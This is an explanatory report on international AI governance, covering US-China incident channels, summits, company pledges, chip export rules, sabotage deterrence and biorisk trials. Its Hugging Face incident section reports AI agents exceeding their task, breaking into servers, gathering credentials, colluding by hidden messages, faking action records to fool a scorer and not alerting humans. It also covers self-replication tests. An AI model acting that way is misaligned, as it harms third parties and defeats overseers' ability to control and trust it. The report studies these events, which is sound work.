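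The parties must first decide what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder who wrote to Agence France-Presse about the plan, suggests a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. If every suspicious probe of a network counts, officials will soon stop reading the messages, but if only deaths count, the warning will come too late. A workable rule might cover any agent that its operator can't stop, and any unauthorised entry by an agent into power, hospital, banking or military systems.

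The governments also have to specify whether each must report its own accidents or only answer questions, and how quickly. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither question had a public answer when they announced the channel. A company's lawyers will ask whether a report counts as an admission of liability. Security officials will worry that describing a break-in in detail teaches the other side how to repeat it.

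A crisis channel between the United States and China also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng are senior enough to set up a channel, but a finance official is the wrong person to deal with an intrusion into a power grid. Each country needs an office that is staffed day and night and can give orders to an AI company.

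The US and Chinese armed forces already have a useful model for reviewing AI incidents. They have written rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and their officers meet every year to review how well both sides have followed them. *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (Global Times, 2026) reports that they met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. A yearly review of AI incidents would give officials a reason to improve their definitions before they have to use them in an emergency.

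### Summits, safety institutes and the Paris Call

A wider group of countries can do some things that two rivals can't, such as testing models together. Britain made the first attempt to gather one at its Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Zhipu AI of China, made the most specific promises of the summit series. They agreed to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those levels. But each company chose its own levels, and no one could punish a company that broke these promises.

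The summits then grew larger and vaguer. In Paris in February 2025, the hosts gave more attention to jobs, energy and access to AI, and about sixty countries signed a declaration that the United States and Britain refused to join. The United States signed a declaration at New Delhi a year later, along with China and more than 80 other countries and organisations, but it dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI and called for voluntary cooperation. This history partly supports the case for small groups. Larger summits produced weaker language about danger, but the subject also changed because the hosts wanted it to, and even the small first summit created no binding duty.

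The network of national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, has lasted better. Its ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. They test some of the same models and compare their methods, because a model's score depends heavily on the test's setup. If two institutes trust each other's methods, a developer can go through one thorough evaluation instead of two hurried ones.

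China is not a member, so the network can't make the most important comparison, between its members' tests and China's. Its members dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025, and most of the institutes can see a model before release only if the company lets them. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could begin to make up for China's absence if the institutes' engineers took part.

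France's Paris Call for AI Security tries to bring governments and companies together. President Macron said in November 2026 that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it, dpa-AFX reported. Eighteen governments are less than a tenth of the UN's membership. His idea of making its principles a condition of selling AI in a market is more promising than the signatures. It would put strong pressure on developers if a rich market such as the European Union adopted it, since few would want to lose those customers. The principles would first have to be turned into requirements that an inspector could check.

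In *Solutions for frontier AI safety*, Gerundino, Mao and colleagues (2026) propose leaving governments out at the start. They argue that official talks are unlikely to produce effective measures in time, because most of the resulting recommendations are voluntary, private companies dominate the field and the great powers distrust each other. They want leading scientists to set up an international network that works independently of their governments. The network would advance AI safety science, build practical tools and turn them into draft standards, which established standards bodies could review and adopt.

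They suggest starting with one or two projects, such as an index that tracks the capabilities and risks of frontier models, or a set of shared safety tests. A small office would coordinate the work, and private and non-profit donors would fund it at first. Most of the tools would be open source, with tighter rules for sensitive subjects.

This approach has a good record in other industries. Leonardo Chiariglione, one of the authors, co-founded the MPEG group, in which rival electronics companies agreed on the standards behind MP3 files and digital television. But those companies needed a common format to sell their products, whereas an AI company can sell a model without a shared safety test. The network would also need access to closed frontier models. Its best chance may be to have tests ready when a government or a large customer decides to require them.

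### Excluded states and promises without penalties

Countries outside these groups have reason to be suspicious. Bessent said in May 2026 that his government would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into its approach to AI and "then roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Barbados might like those practices, but it would have had no part in choosing them. A channel between Washington and Beijing also would not have helped Australia when OpenAI's agents got into its data portal.

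Supporters can fairly answer that other countries would still be safer if the two leading states avoided a war over a misunderstanding. The two states could also meet much of the objection by warning any country affected by an incident, publishing their testing methods and letting others join on the same terms. China's foreign ministry already calls the dialogue an "important pathway" to global governance while insisting on a central role for the UN, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. The excluded states would do well to ask for these commitments before the rules are written.

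Neither the American nor the Chinese text creates a binding duty. By November the two sides had agreed only "in principle to explore" an incident channel, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The lack of a binding duty matters less for warnings about accidents, because a government that warns its rival about a runaway agent lowers its own risk of retaliation. It therefore has a reason to keep the promise even if nobody can punish it for silence.

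Small groups have the same trouble as the UN when a promise would require giving up a lead. So far they have agreed only to talk, test and warn. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Agence France-Presse that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### What the companies have offered

Companies could in theory act faster than any government, since a chief executive can postpone a model with one email. Part of the call for them to do so came from their own staff, in the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees can't commit a company to anything, but they know what happens inside it and are expensive to replace.

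Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but that statement did not commit his company to any action. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested a few days later that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

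Two companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. No company accepted a shared limit on how fast it develops AI, although some have paused particular training runs. The evaluators could still be valuable, because from inside a company they can watch a model during training, when there is still time to stop, and hear engineers' worries in informal conversation. How much the public gains depends on the contract, especially on who chooses and pays the evaluators and whether they may publish findings the company dislikes.

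Coordinating the pace is much harder, partly because it may be illegal. American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to hold back their next models for six months, their customers would have less choice, and a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. The companies' good intentions would be a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would make buildings unsafe. The Court said that the law assumes competition is good for the public, and that engineers who disagreed should take their case to Congress.

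Each company can decide alone to slow down without breaking this rule, as Anthropic decided alone to admit evaluators. Companies can probably also warn each other about dangers, such as a model that has learned to behave well only during tests. Sharing such warnings is legally much safer than agreeing on a release date. A joint slowdown would need a government's help. Congress could pass an exemption, or a regulator could order the delay itself, since a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring. A slowdown that included Chinese companies would need legal protection in China as well.

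Critics also suspect the companies' motives, because a slowdown could protect the leaders from newcomers and expensive safety rules could drive out small competitors. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told a congressional committee "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture", meaning that they must not steer regulation to suit themselves. He preferred to expand open models.

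The suspicion is reasonable, but it applies to some measures much more than others. An evaluator inside Anthropic costs the company money and learns its secrets, but does nothing to stop a start-up. A $50 million licence would barely affect Anthropic but would put the start-up out of business. A cap on the size of training runs would at first hurt the leading companies most, because they would have to wait while others caught up. That gives them a selfish reason to insist that any cap also apply to their rivals, including Chinese ones, which they can't arrange by themselves.

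## The case against global restraint: staying ahead and deterring rivals

Only governments could extend a slowdown to foreign rivals, and the American government has refused to try. Its officials think the United States is safer keeping its lead in AI than accepting rules that a rival might break. A few strategists doubt that either a treaty or a lead will keep the peace. They expect the fear of sabotage to restrain both superpowers.

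### What the United States has rejected

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The General Assembly had created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue a month earlier. He repeated this position at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where he blamed "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to the Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). He returned to the Security Council in September 2026, on the day Altman and Amodei spoke there, and rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

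President Trump went further at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Read literally, this would rule out national laws as well. But in the same speech he said that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to China's account of his meeting with Xi that day, he also called for cooperation on "super intelligence".

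Kratsios gives the better account of his government's objection, which is to an international body with authority over American developers. He accepts international dialogue and national regulation, and told other countries at the Council that Americans would make their own laws and "You should do the same for your people".

No UN body has the authority to control AI today, so opponents mostly object to what the existing bodies might become. *‘US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". This fear is reasonable, because many treaties began as non-binding declarations, and some of the UN's supporters openly hope that its AI bodies will gain more power.

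### Why a lead might be safer than a treaty

The most familiar argument against a treaty is that rivals would cheat. If the United States and China both promised to limit the size of their AI training runs and only the United States kept its promise, China would take the lead, and Americans might not find out until it was too late. Supporters think democracies are at a disadvantage because journalists, courts and employees are much more likely to expose a secret project in California than one in a Chinese military laboratory. This is a good reason to refuse an agreement that nobody can check, but the argument would be much weaker if inspectors could reliably detect cheating.

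American officials also worry about who would write the rules. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. A technical standard that sounds harmless can make equipment designed for a police state the default in every country that buys such equipment. A global AI agency might similarly make censorship the default if a majority of its members classed criticism of a government as "harmful" output.

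That objection is serious against a universal body that can make binding rules, but weak against the existing UN, where China has one vote in the Assembly and the United States has a veto in the Security Council. Staying away also gives China a chance to court the other members. At the September meeting its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of pursuing "digital hegemony" and invited countries to join China's own initiative, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

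Opponents also argue that regulation slows useful technology. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Companies do sometimes keep products out of strictly regulated markets. In 2024, for instance, Meta withheld a new image-interpreting model from the European Union and blamed unpredictable regulators. Bad international rules could be harder to correct than national ones, because dozens of governments might have to agree to change a treaty, while a parliament can repeal a law within a year.

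Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a lead gives the leading country time to be careful. A country two years ahead of its rival could stop for six months at a dangerous moment to work on safety and still be first, but a country two months ahead could not. On this view, a treaty that let China catch up would make the last stage of development more dangerous.

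This only works if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead. Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and that he would not "stifle growth", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. If the lead is that large, this would be a good time to give some of it up. Kratsios points to government work with developers on testing and to clearing houses that coordinate repairs to vulnerable software, but the government could do both without a lead. A national lead also does not relieve the competitive pressure between American companies.

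The Brussels Times lists the heads of Nvidia and Meta among those in the industry who want to press ahead "at full speed". They may sincerely think the danger is small, but Nvidia also sells chips that a slowdown would leave unsold.

### Keeping chips from China

The United States tries to preserve its lead mainly by denying China advanced chips. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, has progressively tightened its rules on selling them. Chinese companies got round the rules by renting the use of these chips in data centres abroad, which appeared to be lawful. As demand in China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

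A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or any country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre won't disclose its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knew, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the stated aim, which is to keep these companies from using American chips "to train advanced SI models".

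The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At a realistic speed, 750 H100s would take about eleven years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of the largest training runs of 2025, but about four months to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. The rule therefore allows modest work but hinders frontier training. Connected data centres count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit simply by dividing a big training run among several sites.

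A data centre in Kuala Lumpur that already rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company would have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Its supplier would need a licence to send more chips even if the new customers were all Malaysian, because the rule also covers shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks too many chips are diverted. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report what they receive. BIS will decide case by case whether to license data centres with Chinese customers, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so some may well get permission.

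This rule extends very far abroad for a government that rejects global rules, and it may exceed the government's legal authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its rules did not cover renting computing power, and that it had backed a bill to extend its authority. BIS now claims that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. The government also seems divided over the rule. BIS (2026) unusually announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

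Some opponents of slowing AI dislike chip controls too. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called them a failure in 2025 because they had encouraged China to develop its own chips. He had an obvious interest in selling to China, but the argument doesn't depend on his motives. Chip controls can also provoke retaliation. China has suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

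It is hard to say how much the controls have achieved. Scher and colleagues estimated that, after three years of controls, the nearest Chinese company was only about six months behind, but nobody knows how close it would have been with unlimited chips. The controls also do little to protect finished models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule removed a licence requirement, never enforced, for exporting the weights of some advanced models. That requirement would not have stopped theft, but a country that relies on its lead needs to guard its models at least as carefully as its chips.

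### The White House accord

At home, the administration prefers voluntary commitments to laws. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it cannot be enforced in court.

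Supporters can point out that the companies signed within weeks of the summer's hacking incidents, while a law might have taken years. An outside auditor could also find problems that a company's managers would rather not look for. But if the auditor recommends delaying a profitable model, the company can refuse. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against a company that misleads customers about its promises, but this is a slow and indirect way to stop a dangerous training run. The accord also doesn't apply to Chinese companies or to American companies that didn't sign.

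### What delay would cost patients

The main health argument against restraint is Ray Kurzweil's objection that a pause would hold back medicine. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggested that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He now wants to pace development, so it is possible to believe in these benefits without supporting a race.

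Weighing this argument against the risk of catastrophe requires estimates of how many people would die because of a delay and how much the delay would change the chance of catastrophe. Surveys usually ask experts for the total chance of catastrophe, not how much a delay would change it. Waiting is pointless if the risk is 20% whether or not developers wait, but it could be well worth it if the risk is only 1% and waiting removes half of it.

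All the estimates in this example are invented. Suppose a five-year delay postpones treatments that would save 2 million lives a year, so 10 million more people die. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and that the chance of one without a delay is 2%.

| Effect of the delay on the chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths from catastrophe | Deaths from later treatments | Overall result |
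|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 2% to 1% | 80 million fewer | 10 million more | 70 million lives saved |
| Falls from 2% to 1.95% | 4 million fewer | 10 million more | 6 million lives lost |
| Rises from 2% to 2.5% | 40 million more | 10 million more | 50 million lives lost |

The delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.125 percentage points, or 1 in 800. Because that change is small, people who take extinction seriously find the case for waiting strong. The third row shows what believers in an American lead expect if only the United States waits and a less careful rival takes the lead. They and the doctors can agree on the value of a life and still disagree about whether a delay makes catastrophe more or less likely.

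With more optimistic estimates of AI's benefits, a delay must reduce existential risk by more to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, a five-year delay would lead to 150 million preventable deaths, and would have to cut the risk by almost 2 percentage points to be worthwhile. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones presents a model with a similar result. In it, people should accept much more existential risk for longer lives than for higher incomes, because extra money matters less as people get richer.

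Other considerations make a halt easier to justify. Counting years of life instead of lives favours waiting, because many of the people a new treatment would save are old, while extinction would also kill every child. Counting people not yet born favours waiting overwhelmingly. A halt that spared specialised medical AI, like the one in the MIRI draft, might also harm patients less than Andreessen suggests, especially if slow clinical trials are what delays new drugs.

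### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) offers the other alternative to a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time and later took charge of AI development at Meta. They predict what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI.

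Suppose China learns that an American project is close to superintelligence. If the Americans keep control of the system, they might be able to use it to overpower China's defences, perhaps even its nuclear forces. If they lose control of it, it might destroy China along with everyone else. Either outcome would threaten China, so it has a strong reason to disrupt the project before it succeeds. The United States would have the same reason to disrupt a Chinese project.

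China could start the sabotage covertly. Its spies would find out what the project was doing, and then hackers or a bribed employee might corrupt a training run so that the model performed worse than expected. If that failed, China could openly attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort it could fire missiles at the building.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this threat could keep the rivalry stable because it doesn't depend on trust. Data centres are large, expensive and easy to damage. A government that expects sabotage gains little from rushing ahead, and may prefer to move slowly and visibly enough to keep its rival calm. They say the two superpowers are already in roughly this position. To make it safer, they suggest that governments say in advance which projects would provoke them and how they would respond. They also suggest building the largest data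 centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and using inspections to show that ordinary commercial AI isn't a secret bid for dominance.

MAIM doesn't replace competition entirely. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want the United States to make more of its own chips, and to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists. But they warn against a crash programme to build superintelligence first, because China would probably notice and respond. This challenges the idea that a large lead is safe. When Trump told the UN that "whoever wins, superintelligence wins", he gave China a strong reason to stop the United States from winning.

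### Detection, thresholds and escalation

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return. The comparison is loose, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state has to strike first, at a project that hasn't hurt anyone yet. A closer precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

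A state also has to know when to strike. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is much harder than Hendrycks and his co-authors admit. Satellites can detect a new data centre but not a better training method, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its models are answering customers or designing their successors. A state could therefore miss the real danger or attack a harmless project.

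Even perfect spying wouldn't settle what should count as a bid for dominance. A nuclear test is an obvious event, but AI may improve a little each month, with no single step that seems worth a war. David Abecassis of MIRI, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that deterrence needs clearer red lines, drawn early enough that a state still has time to act. An earlier line gives states more time but forbids more AI development. If it allowed only training runs smaller than today's, China would have to threaten to attack existing businesses.

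In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford is sceptical that sabotage would work. A missile can destroy chips, but a developer can keep copies of a model's weights elsewhere, and its engineers would still know how they made the model. Sabotage might delay the victim by only a few months and leave it angrier and better hidden. Developers who expected sabotage would also be more likely to scatter their chips or put them underground, which would make detection even harder.

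The worst danger is escalation. The United States would probably treat a missile strike on a data centre in Texas as an act of war, and might retaliate before it knew whether more missiles were coming. The threat of American retaliation might also fail to deter China if Chinese leaders believed they were about to fall permanently under American power. They would have an incentive to strike while they still could, perhaps on poor evidence.

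In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics that states have long practised deterrence with imperfect intelligence and ambiguous red lines. That is true, since neither superpower in the Cold War knew exactly what would make the other use nuclear weapons. But the two came close to war by mistake, and spent decades building hotlines and negotiating limits to make that less likely. A stable version of MAIM would need similar work. The United States and China would have to agree on what they would not tolerate and let each other see enough to check that neither had done it. This is much of what a treaty would require, and each government would also have to accept that the other might bomb its data centres.

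## How strong is the evidence that AI threatens health and survival?

Whether a government should admit foreign inspectors, halt AI or threaten a rival's data centres depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. Researchers can measure some of the danger directly, such as by testing whether a chatbot helps an amateur in a biology laboratory. They can also study accidents in which AI systems went beyond their limits. Claims about extinction rest on argument and expert opinion because researchers can't observe human extinction. The doctors' evidence that job loss damages health is stronger than most of this evidence, but it has little bearing on survival.

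### A laboratory trial of biological misuse

The best test of whether AI helps amateurs with dangerous biology is a randomised trial of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Earlier laboratory trials had ten participants or fewer.

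The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody received a protocol, so participants had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

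Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is most likely, but AI might have cut the success rate by a quarter or more than doubled it.

The trial can't rule out a moderate effect, because so few people completed the core sequence. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete it. At the actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

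### What newer models can do

The participants used models from mid-2025 and failed partly because those models gave them bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A later analysis of the participants' chats by SecureBio, an American biosecurity group, and the RAND Corporation found the same problem, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models could help novices more, because better models correct wrong advice. They might not have helped much if the novices had failed only because they lacked manual skill in the lab.

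Newer models get more answers right. On SecureBio's test of laboratory troubleshooting, leading virologists scored 22% on average, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, Hindustan Times reported in May 2026. Novices using AI scored 28% on the same test, so they missed many of the answers the models could give on their own. Better software or more practice could close some of that gap.

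Computer-based studies find much larger effects than the laboratory trial did. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes one in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in the institute's internal studies. That seems to conflict with the Massachusetts trial, but AISI may have chosen different tasks or given people more help.

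Nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial of a 2026 model. In November the American company Reflection tested whether novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with its new model, Beam, than with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that this small study involved no laboratory work and that its result was not statistically significant. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Comparing a new model with one already in circulation is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but if every company does this, each model can look safe because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

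Developers also publish system cards, which are reports comparing a new model's abilities with danger thresholds the developer has chosen. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to make biological weapons. Being unable to rule this out is weaker evidence than a finding that the models would help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports one test from that period in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance by a factor of 2.53 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 improved it by a factor of 1.70.

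Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 warns that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concludes that the model did not cross the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic knows the model better than anyone, but it also earns money from releasing it, so an outside body should check its conclusion about the threshold.

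Even a large improvement in skill might not lead to many more attacks. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim points out that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the expertise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make a weapon from anthrax before it killed 13 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found AI made novices five times as successful, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

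However, violent groups are willing to use these tools. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants using several chatbots, including for help designing explosives. AI probably makes a biological attack more likely, but nobody can yet say by how much.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is probably the best-documented case of AI agents exceeding their authority. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining it. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

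OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was meant to work alone and use only one specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave each other messages. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, getting into its servers and reading private records. Most were copies of an internal research model, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were "operating under reduced safeguards".

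The agents seem to have been trying to get a good score. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed an automatic scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that cheated. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. Of 100 agents that took part in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 66 in gaining credentials or infrastructure more generally. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check for cheating, so a simple cheat would have worked.

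The motives that the investigators listed don't suggest malice, but the agents often knew that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found at most six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried.

Some agents also learned to fake the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small and obvious tests. These agents were trying to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his own summary of the inquiry, writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

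This behaviour supports part of Armitage and others' theory about loss of control. As the theory predicts, agents with a trivial goal collected credentials, access and allies. But the theory also predicts that such systems will protect themselves from shutdown, whereas many of these agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to get information for the other agents.

The inquiry had serious limits. The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential details. The records were so long that the investigators relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The agreed scope also left out the most important question, which is whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.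 METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Other companies have had similar accidents. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

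### From a break-in to extinction

An AI system that breaks into a company to improve its test score is still far from one that could cause human extinction. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND considered how an AI might do so through nuclear war, engineered disease or changes to the climate. They thought it would need to adopt extinction as an objective, control important physical systems, deceive people while it prepared, and keep running without human maintenance. They concluded that this would be extremely difficult but could not rule it out.

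The July agents showed some persistence and a little deception, but they did not show that they could survive on their own. Most stopped when a large group of runs ended at once, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face then locked out the rest. AISI reported in December 2025 that models' success rate on self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. But Transformer notes that the institute thought the models would probably fail outside a controlled setting, and had no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to copy itself.

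Killing everyone is also harder than killing a great many people. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to reach people in nearly every environment on Earth and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves. For engineered disease, the review cites one study that calls the chance of extinction "extremely low" and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of up to 1 in 30 this century. These estimates conflict, and neither is a measurement. A permanent loss of control might take fewer steps, because it wouldn't require killing anyone.

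People who fear superintelligence reply that such a system could find methods no human has considered, and that clear evidence of the danger might arrive only when it was too late to act. This is a good reason not to require such evidence before believing in the risk. But it also means the Hugging Face incident can confirm only the early steps of the argument, and confidence in the later ones must rest on other grounds.

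### What experts believe

The largest survey on the question, conducted in late 2023, received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Armitage cited this survey's odd forecasts about automation. In one version of the question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In another, the cause was people's inability to control advanced AI, and a third added a limit of 100 years. According to *Extinction of the human species*, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

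The median answer was 5% to the general question and 10% to the question about losing control. If both groups held the same beliefs, the second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one way in which AI could cause the outcome. The respondents were probably giving rough impressions. Only about 15% of the people contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The results show that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, but they are poor evidence that the risk is 5% or 10%.

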